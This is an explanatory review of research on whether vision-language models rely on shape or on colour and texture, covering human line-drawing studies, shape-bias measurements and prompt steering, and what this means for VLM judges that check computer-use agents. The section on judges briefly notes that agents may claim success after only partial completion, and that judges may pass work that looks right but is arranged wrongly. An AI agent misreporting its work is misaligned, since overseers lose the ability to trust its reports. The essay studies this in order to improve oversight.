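# Whether vision-language models recognise structure without colour and texture, and what that means for oversight

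## What structure, appearance and shortcuts are, and why the question matters

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book on VLMs, mentions captioning photographs, reading charts and inspecting medical scans among their uses. VLMs also operate software through its screens, and other VLMs check the results. Much of this work depends on how things are arranged, such as which box an arrow points to, which cell holds a number, or whether a valve is open. Researchers disagree about how far VLMs recognise such arrangements and how far they rely on colour, texture, background and familiar labels.

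### One teapot in four pictures

A photograph of a teapot shows its outline, its spout, handle and lid, the colour of the glaze, the shading on its curved body, and the table underneath. A line drawing keeps the outline and the inner contours, such as the rim of the lid and the seam where the spout meets the body, and leaves out nearly everything else.

A silhouette fills an object's outline with one uniform tone, which removes the inner contours as well as the colour and texture. *BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026), a set of recognition tests for VLMs, made silhouettes by painting the object white and everything else black, then cropping to the object. How much of the object's structure remains visible depends on the viewpoint. A teapot is obvious in profile because its spout and handle stick out, but its silhouette is a lump when the spout points at the viewer.

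In the last picture, the teapot keeps its shape but has the dimpled surface of a golf ball. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* describes an earlier experiment with this kind of image, in which convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier, relied on the texture. This is a different kind of test from a silhouette, which only removes evidence, because the golf-ball surface also adds evidence for the wrong object.

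### Structure and appearance

Here, structure means the outlines, parts and spatial relations of what a picture shows, whatever the surfaces look like. Appearance means colour, texture, shading, material and background. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) make similar distinctions in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. In their terms, shape covers the whole outline and the form of single parts, texture covers repeated patterns and fine surface detail, and colour covers chromatic information apart from layout.

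Some contours belong to an object's structure and others to its appearance. The edges of a flower painted on a teapot belong to appearance because they don't outline the pot or any of its parts. People easily tell the two kinds apart, but *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* suggests that convolutional networks probably don't, because nothing in their training on photographs marks an object's boundary as more important than a line in its surface pattern.

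A filter cannot remove texture without also removing some structure. Burgert and colleagues measured this on 800 photographs. By their measure, an edge-preserving blur left about 52% of the original texture and 80% of the shape, while an ordinary Gaussian blur left 35% of the texture and 66% of the shape.

Shading is harder to classify because it counts as appearance yet carries information about three-dimensional form. In *Learning to Use Illumination Gradients as an Unambiguous Cue*, Harding, Harris and Bloj (2012) show that a circle that fades from light to dark looks like a bump, and that reversing the fade makes it look like a hollow, though the outline is the same. The effect depends on an assumption about where the light comes from, and their experiment showed how much that assumption matters. Observers looked through a tube at a folded card, with its edges out of view, and judged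 the angle of the fold from shading and colour gradients alone. None of the four untrained observers could reliably tell a fold towards them from a fold away. After watching a short video of the card under the same lighting, four of another six observers could.

With a whole object in view, people do much better. *Qualitative shape from shading* (Norman and Todd, 2025) asked six observers to mark where a bump on a disk began, under three kinds of lighting. In an image 1,200 pixels wide, the marks fell on average 3.1 pixels from the line where the surface curves inward most sharply. In a second experiment, observers traced ridges and valleys on more complicated objects, each lit mainly from the left or the right. The two lightings produced quite different patterns of light and dark (a correlation of −0.43), but the tracings agreed well (0.78).

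A bare outline supplies only part of this. Norman and Todd explain that the surface next to the outline curves like a ball where the outline bulges outward, like a saddle where it bends inward, and like a cylinder where it runs straight. The outline does not show how far each of these regions extends into the interior. One of their examples, a solid with many flat faces, does not look solid when only its outer contour is drawn, but does once lines mark the edges between the faces.

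Texture poses the same problem. The psychologist J. J. Gibson argued that a surface stretching into the distance must produce gradients in the image on the retina (*J. J. Gibson's "Ground Theory of Space Perception"*). *Dominance of Orientation over Frequency in the Perception of 3-D Slant* gives as examples changes in the size, density and compression of the marks on the surface. These gradients are enough for people to judge a slope. *Anchored, Not Graded* (Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments with dotted surfaces that offered no shading, colour or silhouette. People underestimated the slant, judging it to be about 0.56 of its true value when the dots were regular, but they told convex from concave about 86% of the time.

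Stripping shading and texture from a picture removes evidence about form as well as any cues a model might have been misusing. A fall in accuracy does not by itself show which loss caused it.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that gives right answers on usual images and fails when its link to the answer is broken. The idea comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which illustrates it with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned their positions. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original layout, since the moons were smaller.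 Tests on pictures like the training ones could not have shown whether the network was using position, pixel count or shape.

Practical examples of shortcuts include a classifier that recognised cows on grass but not in other settings. Another classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others.

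Appearance and shortcuts are therefore separate ideas. The red of a warning light is part of its appearance, but it is the right cue for an inspector to use. In the star-and-moon pictures, the shortcut was position, which is spatial. Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the task and on what changes between training and use.

### How a VLM turns a picture into an answer

Most VLMs split a picture into patches, then process them with an image encoder, a connector and a language model in turn to produce text. Zhang and colleagues describe the first stages in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, for a 224-by-224-pixel picture.

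1. The model cuts the picture into a grid of 16 by 16 patches, each 14 pixels wide, and turns every patch into a list of 1,280 numbers.
2. The image encoder, a network with 32 layers, passes information between patches, so that the numbers for each patch come to reflect its surroundings. In 28 of the layers this exchange stays within windows 112 pixels wide; in the other four it spans the whole picture.
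3. The connector merges each block of two by two patches into one visual token, a list of numbers in the form that the language model uses for pieces of text. That leaves 64 visual tokens.
4. The language model receives the visual tokens together with the tokens of the user's question.
5. It writes the answer one token at a time.

*Vision Inference Former* (2026) expresses the last step as a probability, $p(o_l \mid o_{<l}, Z)$, where $o_l$ is the next token of the answer, $o_{<l}$ are the tokens already written, and $Z$ is the combined sequence of visual and question tokens.

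A patch 14 pixels wide holds a bit of the teapot's glaze or a few pixels of its edge. That is enough to show some texture, but the outline and the position of the spout exist only as relations between patches. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) note that a standard vision transformer, the usual type of patch-based encoder, can register an arrangement only through the exchange of information between patches.

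Training also affects which visual features a model uses. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), developers first trained only the model's connector, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images, visual knowledge and text in pictures, and then trained all three modules together on about a trillion tokens. Training of this kind adjusts a model to predict text, and it strengthens the model's use of whatever in the picture helps. If the glaze and the table are enough to predict the word "teapot", that objective gives no particular weight to the spout.

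Some designs leave out the encoder and feed the patches almost directly to the language model, whose early layers then do the encoder's job. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs at matched sizes and found that the models without an encoder needed more computation to reach the same quality on images and text. They extrapolate that these models would catch up at around 10²² operations, roughly a thousandth of what a recent flagship model uses in pretraining, but would need considerably more for screens, text in images and captions.

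### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Does the model recognise shape?" can mean at least three things, and each calls for its own pictures.

One question is which cue a model follows when shape and texture conflict, as in a picture of a teapot with the texture of a golf ball. The usual measure is shape bias, the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. A second question is whether a model can recognise an object from structure alone, which a silhouette or a line drawing tests. A third is whether the model registers how parts are arranged, which requires a test that moves the parts without changing them. Doshi and colleagues built pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals.

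Success on one of these tests does not guarantee success on the others. A model may answer "golf ball" and still name the teapot's silhouette without trouble. Burgert and colleagues explain that a model may follow one cue in a conflict image because it is more conspicuous, yet depend heavily on the other cue in ordinary photographs. They add that in the most widely used set of conflict images, which includes a boat with the texture of a chair, the texture covers the background as well as the object. That gives texture an advantage that has little to do with what a model can recognise. Doshi and colleagues point out that shape bias is a relative measure, which rises if shape recognition improves or texture recognition gets worse. A high shape bias may therefore mean only that a model recognises texture badly.

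Naming a silhouette does not prove that a model has registered the arrangement of its parts either, because the model might recognise the object from the curve of a spout, wherever the spout sat. Doshi and colleagues found a similar gap between shape bias and sensitivity to arrangement. Three training methods that raised shape bias, including training on pictures with altered textures, brought little or no gain on their rearranged pictures.

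In *Semantic Apertures*, Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou (2026) distinguish the ability to recognise an isolated shape from the ability to respond to the same shape amid other visual content. They add that a wrong answer does not show whether the model lacked the structural information or had it but did not use it.

### VLM judges and the argument under test

A VLM judge is a VLM that checks, scores or approves something based on images. The simplest version appears in *CUAAudit* (2026), which studies models that audit computer-use agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by clicking and typing in ordinary software. The judge receives the task description and a screenshot of the final screen, then outputs "done" or "not done" and a confidence between 0 and 1.

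*AgentHorizon* (2026) concerns longer tasks, where the evidence needed to answer a question, such as whether the agent shared a sensitive file with the right people, may be scattered across hundreds of screenshots and action logs. It distinguishes a direct judge, which receives a fixed record of the run in one request, from an agentic judge, which uses tools to search the record and look again where needed. A judge is useful partly because the agent's own report may be wrong. *VeriCUA* (2026) notes that an agent may report success after doing only part of the task.

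The errors can be small and spatial. *OpenComputer* (2026), which compares judges with programs that read an application's internal state, gives the example of an agent that types two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. The colours, fonts and words are all correct, but the second entry is on the wrong side of the thin line between the cells.

This is where the laboratory work on silhouettes and odd textures seems to bear on safety. The argument that connects them has four premises:

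1. People recognise much from structure alone.
2. VLMs lean on appearance.
3. That dependence carries over to diagrams, screens and physical layouts.
4. Oversight relies on VLMs for judgements about such things.

If all four premises hold, VLM judges can be expected to approve work that looks right but is arranged wrongly, including cases a person would have caught. The premise about humans provides a standard of comparison, since without it a model's failure on a silhouette might mean only that the silhouette was uninformative.

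Baranwal and colleagues state the premise about VLMs strongly, writing that a model that relies on texture is "brittle by construction" and calling this a critical limitation for real-world use. Applying this to diagrams and screens requires an inference, because a circuit diagram has no fur or glaze. The misleading cue would have to be something else, such as a familiar label or a standard layout. The premise about oversight is about what people ask VLM judges to decide in practice, and whether the decision also uses anything besides the picture, such as a file or a database record.

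## How people recognise objects and scenes from structure alone

The claim that people recognise much from structure alone comes largely from the psychologist Irving Biederman, who argued in the 1980s that colour and texture are only secondary in recognising most objects. His experiments used line drawings. Other researchers have tested the claim with silhouettes, drawings of whole scenes, and viewers with little experience of pictures, and it has held up better in some of these cases than in others.

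### Objects as arrangements of simple parts

Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, proposed that people recognise an object by dividing it into simple volumes, which he called geons, and registering how these fit together. Each geon is the shape a cross-section sweeps out as it moves along an axis. For example, a circle moving in a straight line makes a cylinder, and a circle that shrinks as it moves makes a cone. He thought about 36 geons would be enough to describe objects, much as about 44 speech sounds are enough for all English words.

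On this account, recognition begins with edges, which the visual system finds wherever brightness, colour or texture changes. It then detects whether the edges are curved or straight, parallel, symmetrical, in line with each other, or joined at a point, which are properties that stay much the same from different viewpoints. Meanwhile it splits the object at deep concavities, such as the notch where a teapot's spout joins the body. The edge properties of each piece identify its geon, and the viewer compares the arrangement of geons with arrangements in memory. A partial match can be enough, which is why people still recognise a chair with a missing leg.

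The same parts can make different objects. A curved handle on the side of a cylinder makes a cup, and a handle across the top makes a pail. To count the possibilities, Biederman allowed for the relative size of two geons, whether one sits above, below or beside the other, and how and where they join. That gave 57.6 distinguishable relations. (The fraction arises because some objects, such as forks, have no fixed top and bottom.) The number of possible two-part objects is then

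$$36 \times 36 \times 57.6 \approx 75{,}000,$$

and a third geon raises it to about 154 million. By his generous estimate, people know 30,000 kinds of object. If real objects lie fairly evenly across the possibilities, two or three parts should single out most of them.

Biederman's theory covers only the first recognition of an isolated, unexpected object. He supposed that people identify sand and water mainly by colour and texture, and that the mental description of a hairbrush or a keyboard includes some texture as well as the main volumes.

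### Drawings with parts or lines missing

Biederman's group tested the prediction about two or three parts with line drawings of 36 common objects. Some, such as a lamp, needed only two parts to look complete, while others needed as many as nine. The drawings showed either all the parts or only the largest few, so an aeroplane might appear as a fuselage and two wings. Each drawing appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by a mask, a jumble of lines that interrupts further processing. The 48 participants named each object aloud as fast as they could, and the analysis included only each person's first view of an object.

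People were almost 90% accurate when shown just three or four parts of a six- or nine-part object. They made hardly any errors on complete drawings, and they named complex objects slightly faster than simple ones. This suggests that people don't recognise objects by tracing the outline, since a complex object has more outline to trace. The high accuracy on partial drawings depends on which parts remained. The experimenters kept the largest parts, but occasionally included a small part, such as an animal's eye, ahead of larger ones because it gave the object away.

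Another experiment removed pieces of contour instead of whole parts, using two damaged versions of 35 drawings. In one version, the gaps fell in the middle of lines, where viewers can mentally bridge them. In the other, the gaps fell at the concavities, and the remaining lines seemed to run smoothly from one part into the next. The handle of a cup, for example, appeared to continue into the rim. The median error rate for this second version was 100%. People mostly said they didn't know what the object was and rarely guessed a wrong name. For most objects, neither five seconds of viewing nor reading a list of the names beforehand helped. Seeing the intact drawings first helped somewhat, but the error rate still exceeded 60%.

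The second version had also lost corners and gained misleading symmetries, so this experiment could not show which change impaired recognition. A follow-up removed up to 65% of the contour of 18 objects, either at corners or in mid-line, without creating false joins. When people saw the images for 100 milliseconds with the most contour missing, their error rate was 54% if the corners were removed and 31% if the gaps were in mid-line. At 750 milliseconds, the error rate fell below 10% for both. People can evidently fill in a lot of missing contour if they have time, but extra time helps little when the remaining lines suggest the wrong parts.

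Biederman acknowledged that none of these experiments tested his particular set of geons, or even whether the number of geons has a limit. De Winter and Wagemans (2006) had 201 people split 88 object outlines into parts, and the cuts often fell at concavities, which supports the idea that people divide shapes there. Whether this division comes before recognition is less clear. Panis, De Winter and colleagues (2008), in *Identification of everyday objects on the basis of fragmented outline versions*, cite evidence that people notice a change in the arrangement of parts faster than a change in a part's shape, which suggests that the overall arrangement comes first. Their own experiments with broken outlines also went against the theory, because people did better on average with straight pieces than with curved ones. Both accounts still explain recognition by structure, and they disagree mainly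 about the order in which people process it.

### What colour and surface detail add

Biederman and Ju compared line drawings with colour photographs of the same objects, shown for 50 to 100 milliseconds. People responded to the photographs 11 milliseconds faster on average, but with a 3.9% higher error rate, so neither format had a clear advantage. Colour did not help even with objects that have a typical colour, such as bananas. However, the experimenters also counted forks and cameras as such objects, which may have made an effect harder to find. Biederman thought the result probably applied only to pictures with high-contrast edges, since colour could help people find edges that are otherwise faint.

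Several later experiments did find a benefit from surface detail. In *Effect of surface characteristics and style of production on naming and verification* (1991), people named black-and-white photographs faster than line drawings, and colour photographs faster still. Surface detail sped up naming even for objects that seemed recognisable from their parts alone. The advantage disappeared when people only had to verify what a picture showed, perhaps because checking an expected answer requires less information than finding a name.

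*The role of color in object recognition*, a meta-analysis of 35 experiments with 1,535 participants, found that colour improved recognition by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. The improvement was 0.43 for objects with a typical colour and 0.18 for the rest, where the effect was only marginal. This contradicts Biederman's finding about bananas, but not his broader point that recognition doesn't require colour.

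The fairest comparisons of photographs and drawings use drawings made from the same photographs. For *Examining the influence of picture format on children's naming responses*, Martínez and Matute (2019) traced 106 photographs by hand and showed both versions to Spanish children aged 8 to 10. In the first of two experiments, 77% of the children gave the most common name for a photograph and 75% for a drawing. In the second, which used different objects and children, the figures were 84% and 81%. Children also gave slightly more wrong names for drawings than for photographs, about 14% against 12% in the first experiment and 12% against 9% in the second.

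Adults make few errors with photographs or line drawings when they have plenty of time. Adams, Sherman and Williams (2024), in *Revisiting Snodgrass and Vanderwart in photograph form*, collected names for photographs of 136 everyday objects. People gave the intended name 94.4% of the time in grey and 94.8% in colour. The figure was 88.2% for a standard set of line drawings from 1980, but different people named a different selection of objects, so the gap may have little to do with photographic detail.

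### Why some silhouettes are hard

People who recognise an object in a line drawing may not recognise its silhouette, which has no inner contours. Wagemans, De Winter and colleagues (2008), in *Identification of everyday objects on the basis of silhouette and outline versions*, converted the 1980 drawings into filled silhouettes and bare outlines. Identification rates for individual pictures ranged from 0% to 100%. With five seconds per picture, students correctly named about 65% of the silhouettes and 62% of the outlines on average.

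Some objects lose the feature that identifies them when only their shape remains. A zebra without stripes looks much like a horse, and a leopard without spots could be one of several big cats. Filling in a drawing can also hide important gaps, such as those between the rungs of a ladder. It merges overlapping parts too, so the researchers moved some animals' legs apart before blackening them. Other outlines are too plain to identify. A circle could be a ball, a coin or a plate, so Panis and colleagues left such shapes out of their experiments. People identified the remaining 186 outlines 82.8% of the time on average, which shows how much a human score can depend on the choice of objects.

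Silhouettes also remove cues to depth. In a line drawing, inner lines meet the outline at junctions that show where one surface passes behind another or where three faces form a corner. Biederman observed that drawings left with only two-line corners tend to look flat, and a silhouette has only two-line corners. The silhouette of a train seen at an angle, for example, lacks the lines that separate its front from its side.

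### Scenes, and what happens in the brain

A scene has many objects and often no single outline that could identify it. To find out which lines matter most, Sheng, Wilder and Walther (2021), in *Where to draw the line?*, had artists and psychology students trace 18 photographs of beaches, city streets, forests, highways, mountains and offices. They combined the tracings of each photograph, then made one drawing from the lines people included most consistently and another from the rest, with about the same amount of line in each.

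Another group saw these half-drawings for 53 milliseconds each and chose among the six kinds of scene. They were right 63% of the time with the most consistent lines and 43% with the least consistent. Guessing would give about 17%. The difference between the two sets was statistically significant, although the paper lists 25 participants and its test statistic implies 15. The more useful drawings had more lines marking the edge of one thing in front of another, and fewer that marked where surfaces meet or bend or that were hard to classify.

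This experiment had no photographs for comparison. Sheng and colleagues write that people recognise drawn scenes as quickly and accurately as photographs, but of the two studies they cite, Biederman and Ju's used isolated objects and the other concerned memory for rapid sequences of pictures. There is therefore good evidence that people can recognise scenes from drawings, but weaker evidence that they do so as well as from photographs.

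Brain recordings help show whether the brain needs extra processing to treat a drawing like a photograph. In *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition for Natural Images*, Singer, Cichy and Hebart (2023) showed people 48 objects as colour photographs, detailed drawings and rough sketches. They located the brain's responses with functional MRI and timed them with magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields. They then used classifiers to predict from the recordings which object a person was looking at.

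Information about the object emerged about equally fast for all three kinds of picture, and in overlapping brain regions. Patterns learned from one kind of picture also applied to the others from early in processing, but the signal was weaker for the more abstract pictures. Participants had seen all the pictures beforehand to make sure they could recognise them, so the similar timing may not extend to a sketch that someone is working out for the first time. For scenes, Sheng and colleagues cite evidence that drawings and photographs produce matching brain activity for the kind of scene, such as a beach, but not for the particular scene.

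### Infants, children and people with little experience of pictures

People might understand line drawings because of how vision works, or because they grow up surrounded by pictures. Sheng and colleagues call the ability innate and independent of culture. The evidence they cite includes a 1962 study of a single child and a 1975 study of outline pictures among the Songe of Papua, which is limited support for a claim about all people.

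Young children can recognise objects from little visual detail. According to the review *Dialogic Book-Sharing as a Privileged Intersubjective Space*, children recognise well-known objects from sparse visual information by 18 to 24 months. In *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children*, children as young as three identified objects from sparse pictures shown for 100 milliseconds between masking images. Temple University (2025) reported that the only computer models to outperform the children had received more visual experience than a human could have.

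Children's ability to recognise objects and scenes from structure alone is far from complete at age three. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* cites evidence that recognition of abstract, cluttered or noisy pictures does not reach adult levels until at least age ten.

Even infants have seen many real objects before they are tested with drawings. To remove that experience, Wood and Wood (2024), in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, tested newborn chicks, which become attached to the first object they see. Each chick lived in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one turning on a screen. Eleven chicks saw an object with realistic surfaces, and another 12 saw a line drawing of one. In the second week, each chick could approach either its own object or an unfamiliar one, often shown from new viewpoints.

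All 11 chicks that had seen surfaces recognised their object. As a group, the chicks raised with line drawings did no better than chance after more than 100 hours of exposure, although four of the twelve performed above chance individually. The chicks that had seen surfaces also did better in two further experiments, one with a wider range of views and one with flat shapes. Because the drawing group never saw a solid object, the experiments do not show whether an animal with normal experience needs any training to understand a drawing. They suggest that, at least in chicks, the ability to recognise objects without surface detail may depend on having seen objects with it.

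### The premise about people, and a fair baseline

Adults can name most familiar objects from a good line drawing, often at a glance, and can usually tell what kind of scene a drawing shows. Colour and surface detail often help a little, mostly when an object has a typical colour. People can identify some objects from a silhouette, but for others a silhouette doesn't help. The evidence therefore supports a more limited premise than "people recognise much from structure alone".

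Nearly all of this concerns naming, whereas someone checking a machine already knows what it is and needs to know its state. Biederman describes a 1956 experiment by Ryan and Schwartz that came closer to this task. People saw a picture of five electrical switches, a steam valve or a hand, and had to say which of four arrangements the switches, valve or fingers were in. They needed about ten times as long as people needed to name objects in Biederman's experiments. For one object in one style of picture, the time could range from 50 to 2,000 milliseconds depending on the arrangement. Cartoons worked best for the switches and the valve, and for the switches this was partly because the artist had filled in the handles to make them stand out. Biederman considered the experiment hard to interpret, but it gives some reason to doubt that people read the state of a device as easily as they name it.

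A comparison between people and a model therefore needs a human score from the same task and the same pictures. Viewing time can change that score greatly. In Biederman's contour experiment, people made errors on 65% of the drawings with mid-line gaps when they saw them for 100 milliseconds, but named them accurately when they had longer. A model can process the whole image without this limit, so a brief exposure disadvantages only the people. Brief exposures are useful for studying what people see at a glance, but unlimited viewing better matches the conditions of someone checking screenshots at a desk.

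Scores also depend on how people answer. Sheng and colleagues' participants could get one scene in six right by guessing, while someone who must supply a name has almost no chance of guessing it. If people choose from a list, the model should get the same list. If both answer freely, they should be scored by the same rules. In the silhouette experiment, the average score was 53% when only the exact name counted and 65% when synonyms and dialect names also counted. Panis and colleagues also accepted "rat" for a mouse, because people could not tell the two apart from the outlines.

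Familiarity can raise scores without improving perception. In Biederman's experiments, reading the names beforehand made no difference, but seeing the pictures did. When children in Martínez and Matute's study saw the photographs before the drawings, they were no longer more likely to give the most common name for a photograph than for a drawing. Sheng and colleagues' participants had already sorted hundreds of other line drawings into the same six categories. Ideally, each person sees each object once, in one version. It is harder to control what a model has seen. Adams and colleagues note that researchers have cited the 1980 drawings more than 7,000 times, so a model's training data may well include copies, and new pictures make a safer test.

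The number of people who see each picture matters more than the total number in the study. If $n$ people each try to name a picture and a proportion $p$ succeed, the standard error of that proportion is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If 20 people see a picture and half of them recognise it, the standard error of that success rate is about 11 percentage points, which is too large to support a claim that a model is slightly better or worse than people on that picture. Panis and colleagues had 18 to 26 people for each picture in each condition. The silhouette experiment had at least 85, which reduces the standard error to about 5 points. Averages over many pictures are more precise, but they can hide the difference between a silhouette that everyone recognises and one that nobody does.

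## Which cue wins when shape and texture disagree

In an ordinary photograph, shape and texture point to the same answer, so a correct answer does not show which one the viewer used. A cue-conflict image, such as the teapot with the surface of a golf ball, shows which cue wins. Researchers have used one set of 1,280 such images to compare people with image classifiers and, later, with VLMs, but they now disagree about what a score on this set means.

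### Making the images

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, built the set from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 categories such as cats, bottles and trucks. An animal's texture was a patch of its skin or fur. A manufactured object's texture was usually many copies of the object side by side, such as many bottles.

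They combined the pictures with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the manner of another. It uses an image-recognition network to compare pictures. The new picture must produce features in the network like those of the object photograph, while the overall statistics of its features must resemble those of the texture.

The same researchers also tested silhouettes and edge drawings, on which networks did much worse than people. But networks tend to do badly on any picture unlike their training photographs, so this did not prove that they depended on texture. Style transfer keeps more of the look of a photograph. The researchers also used only objects and textures that all four networks had classified correctly.

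Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The experimenters told them there was no right or wrong answer.

### Calculating shape bias

In 80 of the images, the shape and the texture happen to belong to the same category, which leaves 1,200 real conflicts. If a viewer names the shape's category on $n_s$ of these and the texture's category on $n_t$, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

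Answers that match neither cue drop out of the calculation. Three invented models show the effect:

| Model | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 720 | 240 | 240 | 75% |
| B | 90 | 30 | 1,080 | 75% |
| C | 720 | 80 | 400 | 90% |

Models A and B have the same shape bias, although B's answers match neither cue on 90% of the images. Model C is no better than A at recognising shapes, and its shape bias is higher only because it recognises fewer textures.

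Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, and they also object to limiting the answers to a few categories. If a network's best guess is "rabbit", which is not on the list, the test counts its highest-ranked guess that is on the list. When they let convolutional networks use all their labels, the networks named the shape on an average of 4% of the images and the texture on 21%. With the restricted list, the averages were 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, the shape bias for the same networks and images is 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted list.

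### From image classifiers to VLMs

In the original experiment, people had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, scored much lower: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 classified an image of a cat with an elephant's skin as "Indian elephant".

The bias depended heavily on training. Geirhos and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped predict the label. This model's shape bias was 81%.

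Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, got a similar result by imitating how children's sight matures. They trained a ResNet-50 on pictures that started out blurred, faded and low in contrast and gradually improved, which raised its shape bias from 34% to 90%. A milder version of this training gave 85%. Its contrast changes alone gave 73%, and its blur alone gave 41%.

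VLMs fall between these early networks and people. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025) asked 19 VLMs which of 16 options best described each image. GPT-4V had a shape bias of 47.9%, and the others ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. Asking for a short description instead made little difference on average. Most VLMs of that generation therefore chose shape more often than texture, but much less consistently than people.

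These scores also don't show how often the models recognised either cue. MoE-LLaVA-Qwen and InternVL-Chat 1.2+ had similar shape biases, at 62.9% and 61.1%, but MoE-LLaVA-Qwen gave an answer matching the shape or the texture on only 59.5% of the images, compared with 90.8% for InternVL-Chat 1.2+. MoE-LLaVA-Qwen therefore named the shape on about 37% of the images, and InternVL-Chat 1.2+ did so on about 55%.

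Gavrikov and colleagues compared 11 VLMs with their own image encoders to see what the language model contributes. They tested the encoders by matching each image to the category names. The VLM's shape bias was higher than its encoder's in five cases and lower in six, with differences from −9.5 to +7.4 percentage points. Only four differences were statistically significant, two in each direction. This comparison shows no consistent shift, although the paper suggests that VLMs favour shape in a way that a plain encoder would not.

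Much of the advantage over ResNet-50 seems to come from the encoders. Many of these VLMs use a version of CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions. The commonly used transformer versions of CLIP score about 60%, while a convolutional version scores about 20%, so caption training is evidently not enough on its own. The transformer design is not enough either, because one CLIP transformer fell from about 60% to 32% after further training on ImageNet.

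### Measurements from 2026

The newest cue-conflict experiments on VLMs do not set shape against texture. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested models from the Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma-4 families, among others, on seven other kinds of conflict. The closest to shape against texture combines the coarse structure of one picture with the fine detail of another. People named the picture that supplied the coarse structure 79.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for InternVL3.5-8B, 55.8% for Qwen3.5-9B and 44.1% for Gemma-4-12B.

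This suggests that newer models still give fine detail more weight than people do. The evidence about shape is indirect, because fine detail includes sharp edges as well as texture. Dropped answers are less likely to distort these scores, since the models usually named one of the two objects in well over 90% of cases.

In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026) made 120,000 images of computer-generated objects from many viewpoints, with and without shading, and asked people and several neural networks to classify the objects by shape and by texture. People were much better than every network at naming the shape, but the gap was smaller when the images included shading. Shading helped people most with unusual viewpoints and networks most with typical ones. Baker and colleagues conclude that networks treat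 shading as another surface pattern and don't use it to work out three-dimensional form. They give no accuracy figures in their conference abstract and don't say whether the networks included VLMs.

### How far prompts move the choice

Unlike an ordinary classifier, a VLM can follow an instruction to use a particular cue. In the 2025 experiments, Gavrikov and colleagues asked some of the models to identify "the primary shape" or "the primary texture" in the image. Compared with the neutral question, asking for the texture had a larger effect than asking for the shape, which often changed little.

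A language model then wrote new prompts repeatedly, using the scores from earlier attempts as feedback. These prompts moved InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias from 68% with the neutral question to as low as 49% and as high as 72%. Accuracy hardly changed. The search used the test images themselves, so the prompts might shift shape bias less on other images.

People are also hard to steer with instructions. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to name the texture and ignore the shape, the participants still had a shape bias of about 70%.

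Newer models follow some of these instructions almost perfectly. In the 2026 study, four models chose the left or right picture as instructed at least 99.8% of the time. When a word was written across an object, they named the word or the object as instructed more than 96% of the time. But prompts to use coarse structure or fine detail shifted their choices by only 7 to 15 points. Telling a model to attend to structure may therefore affect its answers less than a user would expect, even if the model follows other visual instructions well.

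The form of the task also matters. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, tested shape against colour with photographs of toy blocks. For example, they might show a model a green cube called a "dax" and a yellow sphere called a "fep", then ask it to name a yellow cube. The three VLMs, versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o, moderately favoured shape on average. In these naming tasks, the preference was stronger with pictures than with written descriptions. When the task was to find the odd one out, Claude favoured shape more with descriptions than with pictures. In written examples, mentioning the colour before the shape also pushed the models towards colour.

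### What the pictures contribute to the score

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks on a version of the images in which the misleading texture covered only the object, with the background masked. Scores rose consistently and substantially without any change to the networks. For ordinary networks, masking raised scores about as much as training on repainted photographs did.

A blank background makes the outline easier to see, so any viewer that uses shape at all should show some rise. The size of the rise is a problem for the measure because a shape bias of 22% describes how ResNet-50 responds to a particular mixture of shape and texture, and a different mixture would give a different number. Gavrikov and colleagues showed this with a VLM, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, whose shape bias was 59% on the standard images. Adding visual noise raised it to as much as 89.5%, and shuffling small square pieces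 of the images lowered it to 8.4%, with some loss of accuracy.

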